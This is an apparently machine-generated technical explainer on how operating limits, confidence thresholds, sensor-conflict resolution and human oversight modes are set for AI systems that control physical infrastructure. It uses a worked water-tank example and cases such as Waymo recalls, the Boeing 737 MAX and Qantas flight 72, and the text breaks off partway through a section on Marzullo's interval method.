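# Operating limits for AI systems that control physical infrastructure: confidence thresholds, conflicting signals and human intervention

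## AI systems that control physical equipment

An AI controller is any learned system whose output operates physical equipment. It might open a valve, slow a pump, brake a car or turn a traffic signal green. Companies and cities already use such systems to run parts of gas plants, operate driverless taxis and time the lights at busy intersections. Operating limits are the stated conditions in which an AI controller may act and the bounds on what it may command. They specify how sure the system must be before it acts, what happens when two sensors or two commands disagree, and when a person must take over the decision.

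Most of the equipment around an AI controller is ordinary operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Power grids, pipelines, railways, factories and the heating systems of large buildings all depend on OT.

### The control loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop, the building block of these systems. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a command. An actuator (a device that acts on the physical world, such as a valve, pump, brake or traffic signal) carries out the command. The sensor measures the resulting change and the loop repeats, at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

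Take a water tank with a floor area of 20 m² that overflows when the level reaches 4 m. Water leaves it at a steady 1 m³ per minute. An AI controller chooses the inflow, anywhere between 0 and 3 m³ per minute, and three sensors measure the level. (The tank is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.) One pass through its loop looks like this:

1. The sensors report levels of 2.41, 2.40 and 2.39 m.
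2. Software combines the readings into one estimate, 2.40 m.
3. The AI controller decides, from that estimate, on an inflow of 2 m³ per minute.
4. It sends the matching command to the inlet valve.
5. The valve, which is the actuator, moves.
6. Water now enters at 2 m³ per minute and leaves at 1, so the tank gains 1 m³ per minute. Spread over 20 m², that raises the level by 5 cm per minute, and the sensors pick up the rise.

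The level changes by (inflow − 1) / 20 metres per minute, so it rises 10 cm per minute with the valve fully open and falls 5 cm per minute with the valve shut. If the valve sticks open when the level is 3 m, the tank overflows in ten minutes.

NIST's description combines the second and third steps in the controller. With AI, it is useful to separate them because a controller can make a sensible decision based on a wrong estimate of the tank's level. If the estimate is 2.40 m but the water is really at 3.90 m, an inflow of 2 m³ per minute is reasonable given the estimate, but the tank overflows two minutes later.

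This loop is closed because the level affects the next command. It would be open if the valve followed a timetable regardless of the level. In manual mode, a person issues every command.

### Advising, changing a setpoint, driving the actuator

An AI system can operate at several points in this loop, and how much harm a wrong output can do depends a good deal on the system's position.

Some systems only advise. The software recommends an inflow, and an operator decides whether to turn the valve. NIST counts even this arrangement as operational technology (OT) because a person completes the control loop, as when staff switch on another air conditioner after a sensor shows a high temperature in a server room. Strictly speaking, an advisory system is not an AI controller, since nothing moves until somebody acts on the advice. In practice the distinction is less clear, because an operator who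 has accepted the last 500 recommendations will probably accept the next one without much thought.

Other systems change a setpoint, the target value that a conventional controller holds. For the tank, the AI might set a target level of 2.5 m, and an ordinary controller would work the valve to keep the water there. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network run this way at a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every 180 seconds, a learned program decides which equipment should run (two gas-fired heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store) and at which of a few preset levels. Its choices overwrite the rules that would otherwise decide this on the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. The PLC keeps the lower-level jobs,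 such as sequencing the pumps and valves and holding temperatures. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, the old rules take over until it returns to that range.

Under direct control, the AI's output goes to the actuator without passing through a conventional controller. In the hypothetical tank example, the AI controller sets the inflow itself. A self-driving car's software likewise operates the steering and brakes directly.

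Setpoint control is usually the more cautious arrangement, because a well-understood conventional controller handles the fast, detailed adjustments. A bad decision can still cause harm. If the AI system sets a target level of 4.2 m for a tank that is 4 m high, the controller will keep filling the tank and it will overflow.

### Three kinds of AI controller

The trained control policy, the oldest of the three kinds in industrial use, is a function, learned from data or by trial and error, that converts measurements into actions. Engineers commonly train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. The Darmstadt program is a policy of this kind. On a larger scale, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents now control the removal of acid gas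 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa says the agents control the process "directly" but does not specify whether they send positions to the valves or targets to the controllers that move the valves.

A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. Lademann and colleagues report that the Darmstadt program ran stably in the real factory but performed much worse there than in simulation, although calibration against real measurements had brought the simulator's energy totals to within about 6% over a two-day check.

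Perception-based driving systems use learning mainly to make the estimate. The tank requires a single number, but a car must estimate the position and likely movement of everything nearby, many times a second, from cameras and other sensors. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, is a current example. It reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). By late March its figure had reached 500,000 paid rides a week in about ten US cities, according to Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The company's counts measure how widely the cars operate, not how safely.

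Language-model agents are a recent addition to the AI systems that control physical equipment. Because a large language model takes in and produces text, software has to translate between the model and the equipment. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which software writes the state of the plant into a prompt, the model answers, and more software parses the answer into a command that a machine can execute. Xia's own systems are prototypes, and the thesis lists among their limitations that they still need people in safety-critical conditions.

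*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes a fairly small language model (3 billion parameters) that picks the signal phases at ten intersections used by more than 55,000 drivers a day in an unnamed Chinese city. In a six-week comparison with manual control, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1, while daily staff work dropped from over two hours to over half an hour. The team ran the test itself on only ten intersections, and several members work for the company PCITECH. Zou and colleagues also say that limited access and scale kept them from analysing how often the model's hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) would destabilise traffic across a large network.

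The fixed list of phases the model chooses from matters more for safety than the queue lengths do. Every phase on the list gives red to the lanes that conflict with the green ones. A wrong choice by the model therefore cannot by itself give crossing streams a green light together, though it can still hold an ambulance at a red light.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) generalises this into a division of labour. The language model acts as a slow supervisor, adjusting targets and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional control loop running at millisecond rates keeps the plant stable. The last values stay in force until the model updates them, even if a call fails. Du and Chan treat a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size. If the fast loop can absorb disturbances up to some bound, and the model's errors stay within it, the plant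 remains near its proper state.

The argument depends on that second "if", and nothing in a language model guarantees that its errors stay small. For the tank, the bound comes from the pipework, because no output can push the inflow above 3 m³ per minute or raise the level faster than 10 cm per minute. Du and Chan offer the result as a design template, not a theorem, and they call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

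### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from the machinery at the bottom to the office at the top. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use these levels to show where AI appears or could appear.

| Purdue level | What is there | In the tank example | AI uses in the guidance |
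|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensors, inlet valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | The computer that moves the valve | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Records of levels and repairs | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to operators |
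| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents for workflow and data analysis |

Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. Nearly everything in the last column reads data or gives advice. The clearest exceptions are at level 1, where a model may help balance a load or keep a process in a safe state.

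The guidance gives examples but no counts, and RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility of where operators of essential services are deploying AI. A Purdue level also records where a program sits in the network, not what equipment it can control. A language model on an office server at level 4 becomes an AI controller once someone lets its answers write setpoints at level 2.

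### What makes physical action different

Mistakes with physical equipment are harder to undo than mistakes in software. A programmer can usually run failed code again or restore yesterday's copy, although many software actions also do lasting damage, such as sending a payment to the wrong account or deleting a database that has no backup.

Transmitting a measurement, computing a response and moving a valve all take time. When the tank is filling at full rate, a two-minute-old reading is wrong by 20 cm. If a language model needs 30 seconds to answer, the level can change by up to 5 cm in that time. That hardly matters in a tank, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. NIST notes that some systems must compute close to the sensors and actuators to reduce communication delay.

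Inertia is another difficulty, because a correct command given late does not restore the correct state until long afterwards. Ten minutes of full inflow raise the tank level by a metre, and the outflow needs twenty minutes to lower it by the same amount after the valve shuts completely. But inertia also helps, because a slow process leaves time for a person to notice a problem. It also allows less frequent decisions. Heat moves slowly enough through the Darmstadt network that a decision every three minutes was workable.

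Some results cannot be reversed. Closing the valve does not put spilled water back in the tank. Damage can also spread to other systems. In an example from NIST, a communications failure at a power utility takes a large generating unit offline, and the imbalance causes a wide blackout that cuts power to water treatment works and pipelines with no faults of their own.

Finally, the people at risk are often not users. People who dislike a chatbot can stop using it, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi has not agreed to any terms of service. The 55,000 drivers in the Traffic-R1 city did not choose to have a language model control their traffic lights, and Zou and colleagues could not systematically collect their reactions. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" to mean physical safety in this sense, and their examples of systems that can hurt people include dams, wastewater treatment and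 road traffic.

### What operating limits have to answer

Two of the design considerations in the NIST guide pull against each other. Human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations. Yet people may be unable to meet the timing that a process demands, which is why automatic controllers exist in the first place. Simply telling a person to watch the AI doesn't resolve this, least of all where, as CISA and ASD's ACSC warn, a fault can escalate before the operator knows about it. Somebody has to decide beforehand, and write down, what the AI controller may do on its own. For the tank that means answering questions like these:

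- In what conditions may the AI controller choose the inflow, and how far and how fast may it open the valve? The part of the answer that lists the external conditions the system is built for is its operational design domain (ODD).
- If two sensors show 2.4 m and the third shows 3.8 m, what level should the controller act on?
- How high must its confidence be, meaning the probability it assigns to its own output being correct, before it may open the valve further? And does a stated 95% turn out right 95% of the time?
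- Whose command wins if an operator orders the valve shut while the AI controller is asking for more water?
- What blocks a dangerous command when the AI controller is confident and wrong? Engineers use a protection layer for this, a device or program separate from the AI controller that can override it.
- Which decisions must go to a human (a referral), and can the human answer before the water reaches 4 m?
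- If nobody answers, what fallback state should the tank go to? Shutting the inlet prevents an overflow, but from 2 m the tank then runs dry in forty minutes.
- Who gave the AI controller the valve, on what evidence, and what would make them take it back?

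## Setting the limits of operation

The system needs limits on both conditions and commands, because neither is enough alone. An inflow of 2 m³ per minute is harmless when the tank level is 1.5 m but dangerous when it is 3.8 m. Keeping the level within a safe range doesn't stop a controller from slamming the valve open and shut all day.

### The conditions in which the system may act

The practice of writing down permitted conditions comes largely from self-driving cars. SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), gives the examples of a feature that drives only in dense traffic on controlled-access freeways and one that works only inside a mapped boundary around a city centre. Each set of conditions is that feature's operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces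 the SAE definition, which covers the conditions that engineers specifically designed the system for: weather, geography, time of day, and the road or traffic features that must be present or absent. When a car leaves its ODD, either a person takes over or the car ends up in what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, such as being parked on a clear shoulder.

*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets out how to write an operational design domain (ODD). It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, light, data connection) and moving things (traffic and the car itself). The boundaries have to be measurable, so "light rain" is defined as less than 2.5 mm per hour. They can also depend on each other. In ISO's example, a car may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

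ISO distinguishes a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, from the conditions it will meet where a company deploys it. A car whose ODD excludes snow can still operate in a city that gets snow, but it needs a plan for snowy days.

Industrial plants apply the same idea by dividing a measurement into ranges. Within the normal range, the controller operates as usual. At the alarm level, a person has to respond, and at the trip level, a device stops the process automatically. The temperature band for the Darmstadt buffer tank was a simple version of this.

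These ranges describe the process, while an ODD mostly describes the conditions around it. An AI controller in a plant needs both, because the water level can be within its range while the inlet pipe is freezing. For the tank, suppose the ODD requires an air temperature above 2 °C, three working level sensors and no repair work on the pipes.

### The commands it may give

An article published on EngX, the online community of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, starts with four basic safeguards for any AI that takes actions: limits on its access, on how much it can change and on how fast it can act, plus a safe mode. The article focuses mainly on the risk of repetition, because a wrong decision that does little damage once becomes an incident when it is applied to 5,000 cases.

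For the tank, the limits on commands might be:

- The AI controller may move the inlet valve and nothing else.
- It may ask for 0 to 2 m³ per minute, although the valve can pass 3. That halves the fastest rise it can cause, from 10 cm per minute to 5.
- It may change the inflow by at most 0.5 m³ per minute in any one minute, because abrupt valve movements send pressure surges through the pipes.
- Each command lapses after five minutes unless the AI controller renews it from a fresh reading. The inflow then returns to 1 m³ per minute, which holds the level steady.
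- If the water company runs thirty such tanks from one main, the AI controller may change no more than three at once.

Unlike the time limit, the arrangement Du and Chan describe keeps the last values in force when a language model fails to answer. That is fine for a target temperature, but if the AI controller crashed just after requesting 2 m³ per minute at a level of 2.8 m, the tank would overflow 24 minutes later.

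Limits on commands can also do harm, so the 0.5 m³ rule should apply to the AI controller but not to an emergency shutdown. Under the rule, closing a fully open valve would take six minutes, and the water would rise another 20 cm before the inflow dropped below the outflow.

### Deriving the numbers

Engineers set operating limits by working backwards from the point at which harm could occur. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, gives the example of a tank 20 m high that fills at up to 1,200 m³ per hour. The automatic trip needs two minutes to stop the flow. In that time 40 m³ can enter and raise the fuel by 8 cm, so the trip level is 19.92 m. The operator gets five minutes to respond to the alarm, during which the fuel can rise another 20 cm, so the alarm level is 19.72 m.

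Those calculations do not account for sensor error, whereas nuclear engineers subtract an allowance for it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard under which the allowance for random error must cover 95% of errors, with 95% confidence that the estimated range covers that share.

Drift makes this harder. One sensor in the guide may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. Adding the drift over the four six-month periods gives 1%, or 4 cm on a 4 m tank. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5%, or 2 cm, but that is right only if the drift in one period is independent of the drift in the next. The larger figure is appropriate for a sensor that might always drift in the same direction.

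Suppose drift, ripples and calibration errors together can put any of the tank's sensors wrong by 10 cm. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. List the hazards. The tank can overflow and flood the building next to it, or run dry and cut off the homes it supplies.
2. Find the unsafe states. These are levels of 4 m and 0 m, plus any level from which nobody can stop the water in time. At full inflow, 3.9 m leaves one minute.
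3. Set the trip. Detecting the level and closing the valve take two minutes, during which the water can rise 20 cm. Subtracting that and the sensor error gives 4.00 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 3.70 m.
4. Set the high alarm. The operator needs five minutes, or 50 cm. The alarm sensor might read 10 cm low while the trip sensor reads 10 cm high, which uses up another 20 cm. The alarm level is 3.70 − 0.50 − 0.20 = 3.00 m.
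5. Set the low alarm. Somebody may need ten minutes to reach a bypass valve and open it by hand, and the level can fall 50 cm meanwhile. With the sensor error, the alarm goes at 0.60 m.
6. Set the working range well inside the alarms, at 1.0 to 2.8 m. The upper gap prevents false alarms, and the lower one leaves nearly twenty minutes of water if the supply fails.

Between 2.8 and 3.0 m the AI controller may only reduce the inflow. From 3.0 m up, the operator has the valve.

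Steps 3 and 4 assume an inflow of 3 m³ per minute, even though the AI controller is allowed to command at most 2, because a limit on commands cannot restrict the flow through a valve that sticks open. There is no trip at the low end because one that opened the valve on a falsely low reading could overflow the tank.

The five minutes allowed for the operator to respond may be too short. The fuel storage report warns that teams tend to think the right response is obvious and allow very little time for it. It advises them to consider a new operator, or an experienced one who has never seen the alarm.

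### Deciding who decides

Each action now needs an owner, chosen according to how bad the worst result is, whether anyone can undo it, and the process safety time, which is the time between a fault and harm if nothing intervenes. The times below assume a 10 cm sensor error in the less safe direction.

| Action | Worst result | Can anyone undo it? | Time to harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
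| Set the inflow between 0 and 2 m³ per minute, at readings of 1.0 to 2.8 m | Level drifts out of range | Yes, if someone notices in time | 18 minutes or more | AI controller; the operator can override |
| Raise the inflow above 2 m³ per minute after a shortage | Overflow | No | 11 minutes or more | AI controller proposes, operator approves |
| Let the level fall below 1.0 m for cleaning | Homes lose water | Partly, by refilling | Under 18 minutes | AI controller proposes, operator approves |
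| Shut the inlet at a reading of 3.70 m | Supply runs short later | Yes | 2 minutes if nothing acts | The trip, without asking anyone |
| Change a trip or alarm level, or switch off a sensor | Overflow without warning | No | Unknown until the next fault | Plant engineer; the AI controller has no access |

Some actions fit none of these rows. If an action could cause serious, permanent harm within ten seconds, an operator would not have time to correct a mistake, and relying on the AI controller alone would be reckless. The sensible choices are to forbid the action or change the plant. A narrower inlet pipe, limited to 2 m³ per minute, would double the time to overflow, and no software could override it. Where the pipework can't enforce a limit, something separate from the AI controller must.

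### Noticing that the conditions no longer hold

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they can't, they may need to restrict the conditions further.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to detect when a system has left its operating limits, using a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

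An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether written rules are met, in this case that the aircraft's position and tilt are within the permitted approach. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. The one used here measures a picture's brightness, colour saturation, disorder and number of edges, and rejects the picture if any of the four is extreme. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the program's internal values for patterns unlike those that accompanied correct answers in training.

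A monitor cannot enforce an operating condition that no sensor measures. In the experiment, the operational design domain (ODD) required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset contained no weather records, so the ODD monitor could check only the aircraft's position and tilt. When the team added artificial fog to the test pictures, the monitor could not detect that conditions were outside the ODD.

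The other two monitors can catch things that nobody wrote down, but they also raise false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* therefore recommends setting numerical targets for detections and false alarms when engineers first specify the system. For example, a monitor that checks the tank every minute and gives a false alarm on 1% of checks will produce about 14 false alarms a day. If unfamiliar conditions come up once a month, the operator sees about 430 false alarms for each real one.

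### Conditions missing from the specification

It is hard to set limits for conditions that nobody thought to list. ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the place of deployment, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains (2026)* calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation. ISO makes this gap more dangerous by treating everything inside an included zone as permitted unless someone explicitly excludes it. This rule keeps the document short, but it also permits any hazard that the writers forgot to exclude.

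The derivation of the tank's limits has such a gap, because every margin assumes that 1 m³ per minute flows out. If someone closes a valve further down the line, the outflow stops, and at full inflow the level rises by 15 cm per minute instead of 10. The trip still fires at a reading of 3.70 m, when the true level may be 3.80 m. In that case, the level would reach 4.10 m during the two minutes the inlet valve takes to close, and the tank would overflow even though every sensor and device worked as specified.

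This problem is easy to fix once someone has thought of it. Engineers can lower the trip to 3.60 m, or they can add the outflow to the ODD and fit a flow meter that shuts the inlet when the outflow drops. For this tank, they fit the flow meter and keep the trip at 3.70 m, which adds one more instrument that can fail.

Waymo's cars have had the same problem with water on public roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). The company recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads the software might slow the car and then drive on into standing water (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). The slowing suggests that the software reacted to something ahead, but not strongly enough. Waymo tightened its weather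 restrictions and limited its cars' access to places prone to flash floods.

*Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) describes another recall, in June, of more than 3,800 cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed. A list by zone can miss exceptions like a closed lane on an otherwise permitted freeway.

Then in November Waymo paused its service in San Francisco. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, much as robotaxis had blocked junctions there during a power cut in December 2025. Stopping in front of a flood is better than ending up in a creek, but a stopped car still blocks other traffic, possibly including fire engines.

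One response is to derive the domain from data instead of from experts' lists. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but find it almost impossible to state how the conditions interact. Their method takes recorded operating points that count as inside the domain. Each recorded point *i* gives a new situation *x* a score αᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1, which is high when the two are close. The scores combine as

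α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

and the situation is inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a set threshold. With two nearby points scoring 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The tank's records might show that high inflow always occurred with high outflow. The method would then treat high inflow with no outflow as unfamiliar, even if nobody had written a rule about it. But this works only if the records include outflow. Somebody still has to choose what to measure, and they can forget the same condition at that stage. Records also cover only the conditions in which a plant has operated, which are not quite the same as the conditions in which it is safe.

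### Four oversight modes for infrastructure

The tank's table assigns authority for each action separately. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes a broader scheme for robots and other physical AI systems in critical infrastructure, with four modes of human oversight. The last column applies each mode to the tank.

| Mode | What the human does | Where the proposal would use it | In the tank example |
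|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a power grid in milliseconds | Shutting the inlet at 3.70 m |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can override | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | Inflow of 0 to 2 m³ per minute |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before anything happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Inflow above 2 m³ per minute |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and large outages | Setting the trip and alarm levels |

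The proposal then matches modes to sectors. Energy systems get a human on or in the loop, with a human in command during large outages. Transport gets a human on the loop for routine supervision and a human in the loop or in command for emergencies. Hospitals get a human in the loop by default, while space robots may run fully automated.

The distinction between "on" and "in" the loop is useful because it determines what happens when nobody answers. The action goes ahead if the human is on the loop but is blocked if the human is in the loop.

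The sorting by sector is weaker. A single water tank uses all four modes, so the water sector is too broad to be assigned just one. Sharma and Pursiainen partly accept this, saying that a system may need to switch modes or run several at once depending on the function. But then the function determines the mode, and the sector adds little. Their examples for energy and water are also all inspection robots, such as drones for pylons and crawlers for pipes. We can infer little from a camera drone about how much oversight a system that operates valves needs.

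The proposal's criteria also conflict. It requires human approval for high-consequence decisions, but it fully automates stopping a cascade of electrical failures, which is among the most consequential tasks in infrastructure, because people are too slow. Full automation is probably right for the grid, but it means that time overrides severity, a ranking the proposal never states. The need for speed is also not in itself a reason to use AI, since the tank's trip acts faster than any operator and uses no machine learning.

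Emergencies in transport show why the ranking matters. At 50 km/h, a car that waits five seconds for a person to approve braking travels about 70 metres. The recommendation makes sense after a crash, when the car has stopped and someone must decide whether to move it, but not for avoiding the crash.

Sharma and Pursiainen assign crises to humans because AI performs poorly in situations unlike its training data, but they acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis. They argue from earlier literature and report no trial of the scheme, so the modes are best treated as a vocabulary and chosen separately for each action.

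### What narrow limits cost

Tight limits reduce usable capacity. In another of the fuel storage report's examples, an automatic trip and short response times put a tank's normal fill level 0.48 m below the point of damage, which leaves about 240 m³ unused. A different tank has no automatic trip, and its owner allows ten minutes for people to respond at each step. Its normal fill level is 1.2 m below the danger point, which leaves about 540 m³ unused.

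Narrower limits also cause more handovers. Between 1.0 and 2.8 m, the AI controller can let the tank fill or drain for 36 minutes before the level reaches a limit. If a cautious manager allowed only 2.0 to 2.8 m, the level would reach a limit every 16 minutes. If one approach in twenty overshoots and triggers a call to the operator, the narrower range raises the number of calls for each tank from two a day to four or five. The EngX article warns that approvals that become routine are a risk in their own right, so past some point a narrower domain adds less safety than it seems to.

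Restricting the commands is often the less disruptive option. Capping the inflow at 2 m³ per minute doubles the time needed to refill the working range, from 18 minutes to 36, but it also doubles the time available to catch a bad command and doesn't require calling anyone. Similarly, ISO's car slows to 40 km/h in rain and stays in service, whereas a stricter rule would have stopped it when the rain began. But restricting commands can also create a hazard, because a car doing 40 km/h on a fast freeway endangers the traffic behind it. Owners can widen either kind of limit as evidence accumulates.

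## Resolving conflicts between sensors

The tank's three level sensors read 3.5, 3.6 and 2.1 m. Each can be off by up to 10 cm, so the first two readings are consistent with each other, but the third is consistent with neither. The AI controller must act on a single figure. At 2.1 m it may keep filling the tank, but at 3.5 m the operator should already have control of the valve.

Software usually handles a conflict like this in stages. It checks each signal alone, compares the signals with each other, picks one or combines several, and then decides what to do if the disagreement lasts. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) uses "validation" to mean deciding whether a reading is trustworthy and "fusion" to mean working out the best value from several readings.

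### Checking each signal alone

Four checks need only one sensor:

- A range check rejects impossible values, such as a level of 6 m in a 4 m tank.
- A rate check rejects impossible changes. With the usual outflow, the level rises by at most 10 cm a minute and falls by at most 5, so a drop from 3.5 to 2.1 m in one minute points to a broken sensor. (It could also mean a burst tank, which is a reason to look at the other sensors before discarding the reading.)
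- A frozen-value check catches readings that never change. Ripples keep the water moving slightly, so a sensor that shows exactly 2.403 m for ten minutes has probably stuck.
- An age check rejects readings that arrived too long ago to be useful.

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats a reading's age more gradually. Each reading becomes a range of possible values that widens until the next reading arrives. If a sensor showed 2.40 m two minutes ago, its 10 cm error and the fastest possible rise and fall put the level between 2.20 and 2.70 m now.

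None of these checks catches a wrong value that looks reasonable. A sensor that had drifted down to 2.1 m over several weeks would pass all four.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software acts on a faulty reading from a single sensor. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when that angle appeared too high. According to text published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the original design relied on only one of the sensors at a time. MCAS could also activate repeatedly on the same faulty input.

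Mechanics replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018. The new sensor's readings were off by 21°, and the installation test did not detect the error, according to Medcom.id, an Indonesian news site. On the next flight, the crew received warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The aircraft crashed the following day, killing all 189 people on board (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*). A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the combined death toll to 346.

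The aircraft had an alert for disagreement between its two angle sensors, but the alert wasn't working. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Indonesian investigators criticised this because crews could not document a miscalibrated sensor without the alert.

Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5°, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. An error of 21° is nearly four times that limit. But two sensors can only reveal a conflict, not which reading is wrong. Switching the function off is a good response only if the equipment can operate without it, at least for a while.

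### Choosing among three readings

With three sensors, software can resolve a disagreement over a yes-or-no question by two-out-of-three voting. For example, if a tank's high-level alarm sounds whenever at least two sensors read 3.0 m or more, readings of 3.5, 3.6 and 2.1 m set it off.

When the controller needs a single number, the usual choice is the median, or middle value, which here is 3.5 m. The mean is only 3.07 m because the bad sensor pulls it down. At full inflow, water at 3.5 m overflows in five minutes, but an operator who trusted the mean would expect to have nine. If the bad sensor had read 1.8 m, the median would still have been 3.5 m, but the mean would have been 2.97 m, just too low to trigger the alarm.

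If one of the three readings is wrong, the median still falls within the range of the two good ones. This protection depends on the sensors failing independently, which their positions can make unlikely. Two sensors mounted beside the tank's inlet might both read high whenever water splashes in. The median would then be one of their high readings, even if a sensor on the far side was correct.

The Airbus A330 has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian accident report on Qantas flight 72. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and compared each with the median of all three to catch faults.

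If either sensor's reading differed too much from the median, the flight computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computers rejected the unit supplying that sensor's data for the rest of the flight.

On 7 October 2008, one of the three data units on flight 72 began sending false spikes and labelling them as valid. The first upset went like this:

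1. A spike in the data from sensor 1 made the computers hold the last good value.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so they didn't reject the unit.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers returned to live readings. They accepted the first sample without comparing it with the median or limiting how fast the value could change.
4. A second spike was present at that moment. Sensor 1 showed 50.6° and sensor 2 showed 2.3°, which gave an average of about 26°.

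The computers pushed the nose down, as they would if the aircraft were approaching a stall. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

A plain median would have excluded both spikes, but Airbus had a sound reason not to use one. The system took 25 samples a second, and the flaw was that it left one unchecked. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development missed it. The ATSB found no other case of the flaw affecting an aircraft's path in over 28 million flight hours.

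### Treating readings as ranges

A median gives one number but doesn't show how precise it is. Marzullo's interval method starts from the range around each reading. For the tank, those ranges are 3.4 to 3.6 m, 3.5 to 3.7 m and 2.0 to 2.2 m.

If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true level must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the ranges, because every working sensor's range contains it. The method takes the lowest and highest values that meet this condition. With three sensors and one possible fault, a value has to lie in at least two ranges, so the result is 3.5 to 3.6 m. The range around 2.1 m doesn't overlap that interval, so that sensor must be faulty.

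Software can find the lower end by sorting all the endpoints and counting upwards. It adds one where a range begins and subtracts one where a range ends:

| Endpoint | What happens | Ranges containing this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | Third sensor's range begins | 1 |
| 2.2 m | Third sensor's range ends | 0 just above |
| 3.4 m | First sensor's range begins | 1 |
| 3.5 m | Second sensor's range begins | 2, so the answer starts here |

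Counting down from the top gives the upper end, 3.6 m, in the same way.

Rushby used a proof-checking program to confirm that the answer always contains the true value, provided no more than *f* sensors are faulty. But a small change in one reading can make the answer jump. If the third sensor reads 3.29 m, its range of 3.19 to 3.39 m just misses the first sensor's, so the answer is still 3.5 to 3.6 m. If the reading rises by 1 cm, the two ranges touch at 3.4 m and the lower end of the answer drops by 10 cm. Rushby warns that such a jump could send a "thump" through the controller to the actuators.

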